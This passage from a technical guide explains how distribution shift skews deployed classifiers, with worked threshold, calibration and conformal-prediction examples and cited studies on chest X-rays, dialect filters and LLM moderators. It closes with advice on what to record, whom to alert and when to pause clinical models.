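In the two-group example, raising the threshold to 1.5 for the new scanner fully restores group B's accuracy and leaves group A's unchanged. Correcting the overall histogram with a single threshold of about 0.14 helps very little. It brings the overall share of positive predictions back to 50%, but the model still flags 81% of group B, and group A's recall falls from 84.1% to 80.4%.

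A correction can also help most people at a small group's expense. Suppose 90% of patients now use the new scanner and 10% still use the old one, at a smaller clinic. A team that raises everyone's threshold to 1.5 gets these results:

| | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, new scanner | 65.1% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy, old scanner | 84.1% | 65.1% |
| Recall of positives, old scanner | 84.1% | 30.9% |
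| Accuracy, everyone | 67.0% | 82.2% |

Average accuracy rises by 15 points while the small clinic begins to miss most of its positive cases.

Test-time adaptation could have the same effect, because the larger group supplies most of the data for each update. Direct evidence is scarce. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes one experiment on children's speech in which adaptation slightly reduced the average word error rate but increased it for some children. Dolin and colleagues warn that models that keep learning online can lose accuracy without anyone noticing, and that this may widen gaps for under-represented groups. Both points are reasons to check each group before and after adaptation, but they don't show how often adaptation does harm.

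#### Separate thresholds for groups

People who defend group-specific thresholds can point to the example. After the shift, a score of 1 from group B is equivalent to a score of −0.5 from group A, so applying the same threshold to both holds group B's negatives to a harsher standard, even though it looks like equal treatment.

Opponents of separate thresholds for each group object that two people with the same score would get different decisions because they belong to different groups. This is sometimes illegal, as in the United States, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds also require the operator to record or guess each person's group, and a group's average can be wrong for many of its members.

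Much of this conflict disappears if the operator can base the correction on the cause of the error. For example, setting a separate threshold for each scanner treats everyone scanned on the same machine alike, whatever their sex or race. This is harder for dialects, because setting thresholds by how people write is close to setting them by demographic group.

Another option is to use one threshold for everybody, chosen to protect the worst-served group. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, did this for rare findings on chest X-rays. Their rule maximises recall in the worst-served group while keeping precision above a minimum on validation data. Each pair of figures in the table gives the alerts for rare findings per 100 X-ray studies, then the share of rare findings missed.

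| Threshold rule | VinDr-CXR, 1,500 studies | MIMIC-CXR, 78,946 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 4.9 alerts, 47.1% missed | 6.4 alerts, 86.6% missed |
| Worst group, precision at least 10% | 18.2 alerts, 31.3% missed | 7.1 alerts, 81.1% missed |
| Worst group, precision at least 5% | 38.9 alerts, 26.9% missed | 19.3 alerts, 74.1% missed |

The model and its ranking of patients are the same in all three rows. On VinDr-CXR, the loosest rule cut the miss rate for the worst-served sex from 50.7% to 15.7%. But it raised more than 580 alerts on a test set with only 56 rare findings, so at least 90% of the alerts were false.

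The worst group's miss rate of 15.7% is oddly lower than the overall rate of 26.9%, probably because the comparison leaves out the roughly half of test images that had no usable record of the patient's sex. Pham and colleagues also trained and tested within each dataset, so the study shows how much the threshold matters for fairness but not what happens at a new hospital.

#### Changing the model

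Retraining can avoid the choice between groups by improving the ranking. Kim and colleagues retrained their filter with equal numbers of examples from Standard American English and each dialect, which removed most of the gap. Most of the benefit of a more elaborate method, which minimises the worst group's loss, came from the same balancing. Few operators have that much labelled dialect text, but sampling the scarce dialects more often helped even when they made up a small part of the training set.

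*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie et al., 2025) traces a similar gap in CLIP to its training data. On a gender-balanced set of photographs, the difference in CLIP's accuracy between images of women and men depended on how often each gender appeared with the object in the training data. The paper's method estimates the score that the background alone would produce and subtracts it. This raised both the average accuracy and the accuracy for the worst-served group on several benchmarks, which is a counterexample to the idea that improving fairness always lowers accuracy. However, at least one of those benchmarks groups birds by their background, so the gain may not carry over to groups of people.

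### Confidence that is wrong by class

A skewed model can be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. Before the shift, the model in the two-group example is 84% confident on average and right 84% of the time for both classes. For group B after the shift:

| Prediction | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 91% | 59% |
| Negative | 74% | 98% |

Many workplaces have a person review only low-confidence predictions. Here, reviewing only predictions below 75% confidence would miss about 70% of the false positives, while reviewers would spend time checking negative predictions that are nearly all correct.

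*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured class-prediction imbalance in language models that act as content moderators, using about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters flagged 84.8% of harmless items and missed 7.7% of harmful ones, so only about 52% of the items it flagged were harmful. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 3 percentage points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones. These figures are consistent with a model that is about 90% confident regardless of the input.

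Averaging over the classes hides errors concentrated in one class. Of the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo 2 had the lowest overall calibration error but missed the largest share of harmful content, 54.1%. Fitting a temperature on labelled data cut the calibration error of the general-purpose models to between a third and a sixth of its original size but changed no decisions. An operator should therefore compare confidence with accuracy separately for each predicted class and, where there are enough labels, for each group.

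### Prediction sets that leave out the right class

Some systems return a set of possible classes instead of a single prediction. Conformal prediction, the usual method, uses labelled calibration data to choose a cutoff so that the set contains the true class at a given rate, such as 90%. This guarantee is an average over data like the calibration data, so it can fail badly for one class after a shift.

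In the two-group example, a 90% cutoff includes "positive" when the score is above −0.28 and "negative" when it is below 0.28.

| | True class in the set |
|---|---|
| Group A, both classes | 90.0% |
| Group B, positives | 99.7% |
| Group B, negatives | 41.4% |
| Everyone | 88.1% |

Overall coverage falls by less than 2 points, even though most of group B's negatives have prediction sets that exclude the true class. Dolin and colleagues point out that monitors based on conformal prediction usually react only when the sets grow, and don't identify who is affected. A monitor that reacts only to larger sets would never raise an alarm here, because the sets get smaller. The share containing both classes falls from 13.6% in group A to 10.4% in group B, because the offset moves scores away from the boundary.

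### Too many alarms, or none

Over-predicting a class wears out the people who respond to the alerts. Suppose only 5% of group B is truly positive. Before the shift, the model flags 19% of the group, and about one flag in five is correct. After the shift, it flags 71%, and only one in 14 is correct. Staff who learn that most alerts are false may start to ignore the true ones, so a model with 99% recall can still leave patients untreated. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020 when nurses could no longer keep up.

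A suppressed class causes no such complaints. Each tumour patch that the tissue network missed at Hospital 5 would have reached the clinic as a normal result. If staff check only flagged cases, nobody collects the labels that would reveal the misses. An operator should therefore treat an unexplained fall in alerts as seriously as a rise.

### Predictions that become training labels

The damage can grow when an operator trains a new model on the old one's predictions. Suppose the team retrains the group B model on its own predictions, and this only updates the model's class priors. As before, half the group is truly positive.

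| Model | Predicted positive in group B |
|---|---|
| Original, after the shift | 84.3% |
| Retrained once | 95.5% |
| Retrained twice | 98.9% |

Real retraining also changes the features, so the figures show only the direction.

Human review doesn't always break the feedback loop in which a model trains on its own predictions. Reviewers who see the prediction first may accept it, and a record labelled "tumour" doesn't show whether a pathologist or the model decided. The team should therefore record the source of each label. The best protection is a small random sample that people label without seeing the predictions, which the team should never use for training.

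### What to record and whom to alert

Dolin and colleagues propose monitoring clinical models in stages, testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen, and then which patients are affected. For performance, they distinguish between a fall from the pre-deployment level and a drop below a fixed minimum. Both tests are useful, because a model that performed poorly for one group from the beginning would pass the first test.

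They also suggest testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have shifted between patient groups, which can reveal lower accuracy in some groups even when average accuracy is stable. The search for affected groups should set a minimum group size, or it will pick out small groups that had more errors by chance.

All of this depends on records that the operator has to start keeping before anything goes wrong:

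- **For each input:** the time, site, device or language, the model version, the score for every class, the threshold, and what the staff finally decided.
- **For each label:** who assigned it, whether that person had seen the prediction, and whether the case came from a random sample.
- **For each group:** the histogram of predictions, both error rates, the number of cases behind each figure, and how many people have no recorded group.
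- **For each change to the system:** the date, the reason, and the results for every group before and after.

Dolin and colleagues argue that models that update themselves online make such records hard to keep, because they have no fixed version to go back to. They also recommend tracking effects on care, such as changes in treatment and delays in workflow. *One Size Fits None* (2025) calls for routine reporting by subgroup, based on models for mortality, triage and transplant failure.

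Differences in error rate take longer to detect in small groups. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that an operator needs about 200 cases from each group to detect one group with an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%, and about 800 if that group's rate is 15%. These numbers apply separately to false alarms and misses. A clinic that confirms two cases of a disease a week in a minority group would need about two years to reach 200. With fewer cases, pooling data from similar clinics or lowering the threshold for further investigation is better than reporting that no difference was found.

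An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A sensible division would be:

| What happened | Who should know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| One site's or group's histogram moved | The technical team and that site's staff | Check equipment and software, and label a random sample |
| The sample confirms more errors in one group | The clinician or manager responsible for the model | Pause it for that group, or require a second reading |
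| Staff can't keep up with alerts | The head of the ward or review team | Change the threshold or pause the alerts |
| People may have come to harm | The safety officer, the supplier and, where the law requires it, the regulator | Trace and recheck the affected cases |

The operator should name these people before deployment, and at least one of them must have the authority to switch the model off without waiting for the supplier. Staff also need a simple way to report problems themselves, as the nurses at Michigan did. The operator should also tell patients whose results may have been wrong, which requires records of the model version and threshold that produced each result.
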